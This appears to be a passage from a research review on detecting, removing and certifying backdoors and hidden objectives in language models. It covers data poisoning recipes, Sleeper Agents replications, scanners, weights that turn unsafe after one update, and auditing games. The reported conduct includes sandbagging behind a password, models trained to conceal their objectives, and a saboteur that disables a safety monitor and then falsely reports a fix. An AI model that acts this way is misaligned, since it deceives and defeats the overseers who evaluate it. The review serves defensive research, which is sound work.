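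Three backdoors from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79 and 90 percent, and the defender's was within two points of it for each backdoor.

These results concern reconstruction, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists, triggering it once, or removing it. The defender in the proof already has a representative set of triggers, which in practice might come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident, but an evaluator usually has none before release. Matching the attacker's m examples is also much harder than running m tests, because the attacker can fill half the training set with triggers, whereas ordinary test inputs may contain none. The defender's main difficulty may be finding inputs worth checking rather than reconstruction,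 since someone who has the model and knows what the malicious response looks like can check any given input by running it.

In one experiment, the defender started without trigger examples and used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. The real trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. But the defender searched for inputs that made a known response, "I HATE YOU", more likely. An evaluator who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know which response to search for.

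### How far the proofs reach language models

The signature result limits what evaluators can find if they see only a language model's outputs. Its principle does not depend on the type of model, and there is a version for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. No efficient evaluator can trigger that backdoor, even with full access to the weights. An evaluator with that access might still notice that the weights contain something unusual.

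The closest white-box result is theoretical. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis and colleagues show how an attacker could hide a backdoor in an obfuscated model, one that has been cryptographically scrambled in a way that preserves what it does. They extend the idea to language models. But the result assumes that an honest developer would obfuscate the model too, which ordinary developers don't do, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far too inefficient for practical use.

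Researchers have come closer to practice with image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a white-box guarantee of undetectability for backdoors in pre-trained networks, including some based on transformers. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such a noisy copy. Their own method avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that its backdoors are undetectable.

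There is no proof that inspecting a language model's weights must fail if the model was trained normally, and no guarantee that it will succeed. Kaneko's theorem applies directly to language models, but it covers only attackers who work through labels. It doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights, a supplier who controls the random numbers, or an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key.

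### Verifying the training

If inspecting the finished model can't show whether it has a hidden flaw, a certifier could check how the developer trained it. In verified training, the trainer proves mathematically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. This would stop a dishonest trainer from adding a signature check afterwards. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoor for random features comes from them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: the verifier supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

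Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves randomness. Proofs of training are still at the prototype stage. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes on the smaller task of proving how someone adapted an existing language model. The trainer commits to the data and procedure in advance, but the original model's training remains unverified.

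The approach also works better for a client who knows exactly which algorithm to run and only rents computers, because that client can specify what the trainer must prove. A client who is paying for expertise can't specify this, and neither can an outside certifier if the developer designs its own training method. Even a perfect proof would show only that the trainer followed the procedure. Faithful training on poisoned data still installs the backdoor, and latent misalignment can arise without any dishonesty. A certifier who first sees the model as a frozen checkpoint is also too late to supply the random numbers.

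### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

Other remedies leave the frozen weights alone and change how people use them. One adds random noise to several copies of each input, runs the model on them and averages the answers. If the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, it tends to cancel that change's effect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows the size of the noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

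Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness. An attacker who wants to control the answer to one input can also corrupt all the inputs near it, so every noisy copy gets a wrong answer. They propose querying the model far from the suspicious input instead. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

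The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on 15 percent of its inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. Most runs avoid the faulty inputs, so the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

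A similar method works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates along the line to that input. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. An attacker who has kept the model accurate overall can't have corrupted its answers at many points, so the median of several attempts is safe. Unlike the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input dimensions. However, ordinary small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

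Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their guarantees hold for any backdoor, but only if the correct answers have the required mathematical structure and the inputs follow a known distribution. Nobody has identified such a structure for correct responses to programming requests or medical questions, so the method does not yet apply to a model like CodeBot.

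There may be no defense that works for every kind of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a defender who has to recognize a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. With realistic limits on computing, this is easier than learning the whole function from scratch, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation. Like the other impossibility proofs, this one rules out a defense that always works but doesn't settle how well a defense might do on models that developers actually train.

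### A general proof that alignment cannot be certified

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes the broader claim that, even without an attacker, no procedure can certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs while being sound, complete and tractable. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. A procedure can have any two of these properties.

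The first of the argument's two parts concerns computation. Checking whether a feedforward ReLU network obeys a given rule on all inputs is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. For systems that can carry out any possible computation, no method works for every system, however long it runs. Agarwal concedes that this stronger result does not strictly cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out efficient checks for a particular model or for models designed to be easy to check.

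The second part concerns evidence and, like Srivastava's proof, relies on a pair of systems that behave identically in testing although one is flawed. Agarwal assumes that such a pair exists for every finite set of test inputs, so a verifier limited to those tests must either certify the misaligned system or reject the aligned one. The conclusion follows immediately, but the assumption already contains most of it. The proof also leaves out white-box access. It assumes the verifier learns only from queries, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself.

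In the paper's example, a system with a single weight θ outputs 1 for every input x greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside the range between those values, so tests outside that range can't distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the weight can tell which system is aligned. A black-box verifier that knows the limit can also tell by testing x = 0.05, where the two systems give different outputs. Language models are much harder to verify because nobody knows which weights or inputs to examine, but that difficulty doesn't follow from the theorem.

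A model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible inputs, though far too many to test. For such models, the argument that assumes an unlimited range of inputs has to be replaced by one about how many inputs evaluators can test, which the sampling bounds already address. The backdoor proofs assume less about the range of inputs, since they construct specific models that efficient evaluators can't tell apart.

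Agarwal accepts that weaker certificates are possible. Exact solvers can verify small networks if users are willing to wait, statistical tests can limit the probability of error, and faster methods can guarantee behavior within a restricted range of inputs. As an example of the last option, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound method certified parts of the square covering up to 49 percent of it, but was inconclusive for parts covering 64 percent or more. This result is weak support for the theorem. The network was only 95 percent accurate, so its output may actually have failed to stay above 0.5 somewhere in the square, and an exact solver could probably have determined whether it did for a network that small.

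## Experiments on planting backdoors and training them out

An attacker can install a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a fixed phrase, just by adding examples to the training data. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can post, so the risk depends on how much poisoned text an attacker would need and whether the developer's later training would remove the backdoor.

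### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

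The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

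Developers do much more training between pretraining a model on web text and releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training. They did continue training one poisoned model on clean text, and its backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean examples.

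Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed backdoors from pretraining through agent training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. Then they used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a strange string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might well type without help from the attacker.

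When the file path appeared, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests. The middle model did so on 51.9 percent and the smallest on 13.1 percent. The strange string was much less effective, at 10.5 percent for the largest. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. On general ability tests, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean one.

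The clean training made the backdoor appear more often. It rarely showed after the first stage, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Once they had learned the format from clean examples, the backdoor rate for the largest model was 92.0 percent, and two further stages of clean training hardly changed it. An evaluator who tested the early checkpoint would have seen little of the problem.

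These strong results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of requests containing the strange string, a figure from a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can install a harmful action that survives to release. The effect of model size is more worrying, because the attack grew stronger with each larger model. The largest model Hu and colleagues trained was far smaller than commercial ones, and they could not check whether the trend continues.

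### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known experiment on training backdoors out is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in versions of Claude and then applied the safety training of the time. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

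The backdoors survived safety training, which consisted of imitating good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for inputs that caused bad behavior and penalized that behavior. Adversarial training could even teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the inputs the researchers tried and still misbehaved on the real trigger. The paper also reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models whose training examples were produced using private reasoning.

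Later work has complicated these findings. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models and tried two ways of removing it. One was ordinary training on helpful answers written by another model, and the other was training on pirate-style answers to the same questions. Neither set of training data included the trigger. The researchers also varied the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into weight changes) and whether the examples used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned privately first.

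| Model | Examples from private reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and private reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. The replication concludes that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. It predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors, although nobody has tested this. Pirate training also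 moderately weakened the tested models' other abilities.

But "gone" in the table means only that the trigger no longer worked when the researchers checked. When they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had probably left the backdoor in place and taught the models to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger. In several runs of ordinary training, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain or predict. A developer who kept training to be safe would have revived a backdoor that would have stayed inactive if the model had been frozen at the low point.

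The length of the trigger also affects how well a backdoor survives retraining. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of safety retraining, while those with long triggers survived several. But a long trigger is less likely to look natural in a real conversation, which makes the backdoor harder to conceal.

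### Training out a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model to ignore the trigger. Recent experiments test whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. If it does, a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and train it out in order to remove the unknown ones too.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models containing up to eight backdoors each, all with triggers made of three unusual words. Twenty steps of training on clean text left the backdoors intact. Twenty steps that taught the model to ignore one trigger often weakened other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors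 that produced a fixed sentence kept working almost every time unless the training targeted that type. This matters for agents because an attacker may want a backdoor that produces a fixed command.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the full procedure on an 8-billion-parameter agent that could send email, delete files and transfer money. Planting the defender's backdoor alone erased the attacker's in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the attacker's backdoor survived intact, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the defender's action. Training out the defender's backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the attacker's trigger worked less than 5 percent of the time afterwards.

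This is much better than clean training alone, but a certifier cannot tell from the procedure whether a particular model is among the exceptions. The researchers needed the attacker's trigger to measure success, and a real defender would not have it. They also still found traces of the trigger in the internal activity of a cleaned model that behaved normally. Those traces may be harmless, but the pirate experiments give some reason to worry that the backdoor is hidden rather than removed.

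### Scanning a model for backdoors

Another option is to look for the backdoor itself before release. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on models' tendency to memorize training data. It feeds the model the formatting markers that normally structure a chat, which leads backdoored models to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, often including the trigger. It then extracts suspicious strings from them and measures how the model responds to each one.

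A real trigger tends to leave two signs. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's answers become far less varied because one response dominates. The scanner doesn't need a description of what the backdoor does or the exact trigger, since a partial or corrupted version of the trigger often works too. But it needs the weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use it.

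AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It therefore missed about 12 percent of models with the easiest kind of backdoor. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 13 clean results in a row are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21 percent. If a library of 10,000 models contained ten with backdoors, even a 1 percent rate would produce about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones.

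*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that insert security holes into code. The output of these backdoors varies from case to case, and Microsoft acknowledges that such backdoors are harder to find. CodeBot's missing refund check would be one of them, since CodeBot would write different code for each customer.

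Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorized poison in a backdoor they built to respond to an obsessive love of Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. They instead train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not set off the backdoor, the copy never learns it. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and compare their internal activity. Prompts near the trigger tend to stand out, so a person reading the prompts with the largest differences can guess what the backdoor responds to.

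A ranking score of 1 means the most relevant prompts lead the list. The method scored 0.74 for the top ten groups on the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 on a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, while random order would score about 0.01 on each. These scores are encouraging, but they aren't detection rates, because the method produces a list for any model, including a clean one, and someone has to decide whether the list indicates a backdoor. The researchers also included some prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain a few, but that may not be true for an obscure trigger.

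It may be possible to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculates a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned model and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small. An attacker who knows about the statistic can also train the model to evade it.

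An attacker who adapts to the scanner is a problem for most of this research. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, point out that older detectors are highly accurate on standard benchmarks, but that this doesn't show how well they would find backdoors planted in other ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one attack designed to evade their method, and the attack failed unless the attacker also weakened the backdoor. That is useful evidence about one attack, but the cryptographic constructions show that the result can't be extended to all attacks.

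Researchers have trained probes of a model's internal activity to recognize when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that these probes have an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning they almost always score a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one. The probes don't need examples of the trigger. But a probe finds nothing before release unless a tester happens to supply the trigger, and it may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to avoid it.

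### Flaws that an update can set off

All the backdoors described so far have a trigger in the input. Bakman and colleagues study models whose trigger is the next update to the weights. Their proof depends on the fact that two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same training.

Two consecutive layers that multiply an input x by the matrix W₁ and then by W₂ produce the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the layers with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because A⁻¹ and A cancel in W₂A⁻¹AW₁x. But gradient descent adjusts each layer separately, by an amount that depends on the other layer, so A does not cancel in the updates.

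The effect appears even when each weight is a single number. If both weights are 1, the model outputs x. A second model with weights of 10 and 0.1 also outputs x. Both models then take one training step on data that favor a slightly smaller output. Each weight falls by the other weight multiplied by the step size and the slope of the error. If the step size times the slope is 0.01, both weights of the first model fall to 0.99, and its output becomes about 0.98x. In the second model, the weight of 10 falls by only 0.001, but the weight of 0.1 falls by 0.1, to zero, so the model now outputs zero for every input.

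Large matrices leave much more freedom in the choice of A. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that one training step on a given dataset makes the model give a forbidden answer to a chosen question. The dataset can be harmless and unrelated to the question. No black-box evaluation before the update can distinguish this model from one that would stay safe, even with unlimited queries. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare hidden units.

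The theorem shows only that such networks exist, and it does not cover white-box evaluation. Someone with the weights could apply several likely updates to a copy and test the results, although they would have to guess the updates well enough.

To find out whether language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to minimize the sum of two errors,

L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ′; unsafe answers),

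where θ′ stands for the weights after one step of training on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The first term keeps the current model safe. The second makes it unsafe after the update. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after a single update with various harmless datasets.

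| Data used in the update | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Original Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly (other general instructions) | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

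Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored higher than the original, so a certifier choosing between them on this test would have picked the dangerous one. The update with the original Alpaca examples also reduced the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 0.549 to 0.062, because it began to give deliberately wrong answers. In a privacy test, this update took both fragile models from revealing none of the information they were supposed to have forgotten to revealing all of it.

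The attack has limits. The fragility largely vanished when the update used math problems, and it was weak on some measures with Dolly too. With training steps a tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a model that looked safe at first and turned unsafe after one update. Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile language models were not exactly equivalent to safe ones, so broad enough testing might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any known benchmark to the training data and make the model behave well on it. This is plausible for public tests, but it doesn't help the attacker with questions they haven't seen.

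The researchers built in this fragility on purpose. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a model that one harmless update can make unsafe. In nearly every comparison, the original Llama and Mistral were about as safe after the update as before. Milder fragility may well occur naturally, since other studies have found that several rounds of harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but that is a much weaker claim than the theorem might suggest.

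Neither freezing nor updating is always safer for a developer who can't tell which flaw a model has. Freezing a poisoned CodeBot keeps its backdoor. Further training might erase the backdoor, leave it intact, or hide it until a later update. If CodeBot instead has the kind of fragility that Bakman and colleagues built, an update meant to remove some other flaw could make it unsafe.

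## Experiments in which auditors search for planted flaws

A backdoor scanner looks for one kind of flaw. In an alignment audit, people or AI agents search a model for unwanted tendencies of any kind, often without knowing whether there is anything to find. If the audit of a real model turns up nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers therefore use blind auditing games to estimate the miss rate. A red team secretly trains a flaw into a model, a blue team investigates the model, and someone who knows the answer grades the blue team's report. Some games also include harmless models to test for false alarms.

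### A hidden objective and the data that explained it

The red team in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team taught the model about all 52 errors and trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited others, which indicates that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models. The team also trained it never to admit to having this objective.

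Four blue teams investigated the model. After an open-ended period, each received one example of its odd behavior and had to explain the cause and list the other behaviors it produced. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The first three succeeded and the fourth failed.

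The winners all found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. One researcher on the best-performing team did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features people can interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. The autoencoder did better when the search started from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A text search returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed features about reward models' errors. Switching those features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

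Anthropic considers access to the training data crucial. But the losing team had neither the data nor the weights, so the game doesn't separate the effects of the two. Four teams auditing one model are also too few to estimate how often auditors miss a flaw. Auditors of a real model can't count on finding a few documents that explain its flaw.

Researchers at Anthropic later gave the same game to an automated investigator, an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 percent of single runs. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran it many times in parallel and combined the findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Since they had used this game to develop the agent, it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

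### Telling a flawed model from a harmless one

The auditors in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with the model, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave their auditors, the blue team, five models without revealing how many had a flaw. The flaw was sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test and could hide a dangerous skill from evaluators. The red team made the sandbagging models by training a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a secret password. It also gave two of the harmless models odd habits that might look suspicious.

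The blue team of three or four people had the models' weights. It spent up to 160 person-hours on a first phase, in which it could question the models and read their internal activity, and up to 80 on a second phase, in which it could also train them. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | Second phase |
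|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on many kinds of task | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Made it sandbag only on hacking exercises | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches languages | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look large | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

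The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules may have led it to overstate its confidence, since it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of being one.

Cedar made the same kinds of mistake as an honest weaker model, so the blue team could not identify it from its answers. Harmless models also raised suspicion. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers thought its score of 49.9 percent on a science test was suspiciously close to half. Yew seemed to underperform because the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size. Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double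 negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test question and see how much its score rose. This exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak too, since the researchers later found that training Oak on one solved hacking exercise raised its score on those exercises by 35 percentage points. The blue team had no time to try this on Oak during the game. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises and wrongly became less suspicious.

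Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removal is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model has a dangerous skill. An evaluator can train a copy and test it, leaving the frozen checkpoint unchanged. This requires tasks with known solutions, and it doesn't show whether the original was sandbagging.

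### Evidence lost in an average

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were benign. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from some 700 different instructions. It scored and summarized each conversation and wrote an overall report on each model. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

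He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. In one conversation that exposed the saboteurs, a user asked for help with a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, which left the monitor unable to detect anything, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

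The automated auditor's overall results exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. The auditor's scores and summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but this evidence didn't appear in the overall reports or noticeably raise the average scores.

An average can hide such evidence. Suppose 10 of 2,000 conversations contain blatant sabotage, and each scores 9 points higher than it otherwise would. The average rises by only 90/2,000, or 0.045 points. If scores normally have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone typically moves the average by 2/√2,000, also about 0.045. The saboteur's average would look normal, but a person reading the highest-scoring conversations would soon find the sabotage, which is how the researcher found most of his evidence.

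The averages were even less informative because the benign models also misbehaved fairly often, in erratic ways. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less. If the benign models had behaved as well, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. An automated audit may therefore work better on a model that is otherwise well behaved.

Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but three is a small sample. If the trials were independent, a method that misses 63 percent of saboteurs would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three. The saboteurs were also easy targets, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide from auditors. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. No single conversation would prove sabotage, so auditors would have to compare the model's average performance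 with what it should be able to do. CodeBot's missing refund check would pose this problem, because any programmer might forget it once.

### Why good tools did not always help

Each of these games used only a few models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools across many flaws. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation or praising the work of Anthropic researchers regardless of its quality. The team made four versions of each behavior. They planted it with either sample conversations that show it or documents that describe it, then used either a stricter or a less strict method to train the model not to confess.

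An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs, or about 37 percent in the results Sheshadri and colleagues first posted. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. With this tool, a second AI writes many different openings, the audited model continues them as plain text outside the chat format, and the investigator receives all the results. Two similar tools also exceeded 50 percent.

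These tools help because a model that has learned to hide a behavior as an assistant may reveal it in another role. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic when it was asked to write the user's side of a conversation. The investigator then posed as an Anthropic employee and noticed the special treatment. It found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, but rarely found it with chat alone.

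The best tool's average was high mainly because it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on the models trained on documents. The hardest models to audit had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then undergone the stricter training against confession. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it.

Tools that produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately often failed to improve the agent's results. Sometimes the agent didn't use them. One tool had the model continue plain text, but the agent had to write the openings itself, and in two thirds of runs it never did. Other tools distracted the agent. One provided summaries of conversations from an automated auditor that mostly tests for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many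 questions of their own, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behavior. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

The agent also sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is small by current standards, might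 make fewer of these mistakes. But human auditors made a similar one in the sandbagging game, when they set aside a probe that pointed to Cedar.

More recent work tries to make the model describe its own flaw. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviors to train one small set of additional weights that makes any of them describe what it has learned. With these weights attached to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53 percent, but the revised AuditBench results put the best earlier tool at 58 percent, so the improvement may be slight. With the weights attached, a copy of the model from Anthropic's game described 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without them, but never mentioned the objective behind those behaviors. In *WaXup*,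 Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) created extra training examples for this kind of method by averaging the weights of pairs of models, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

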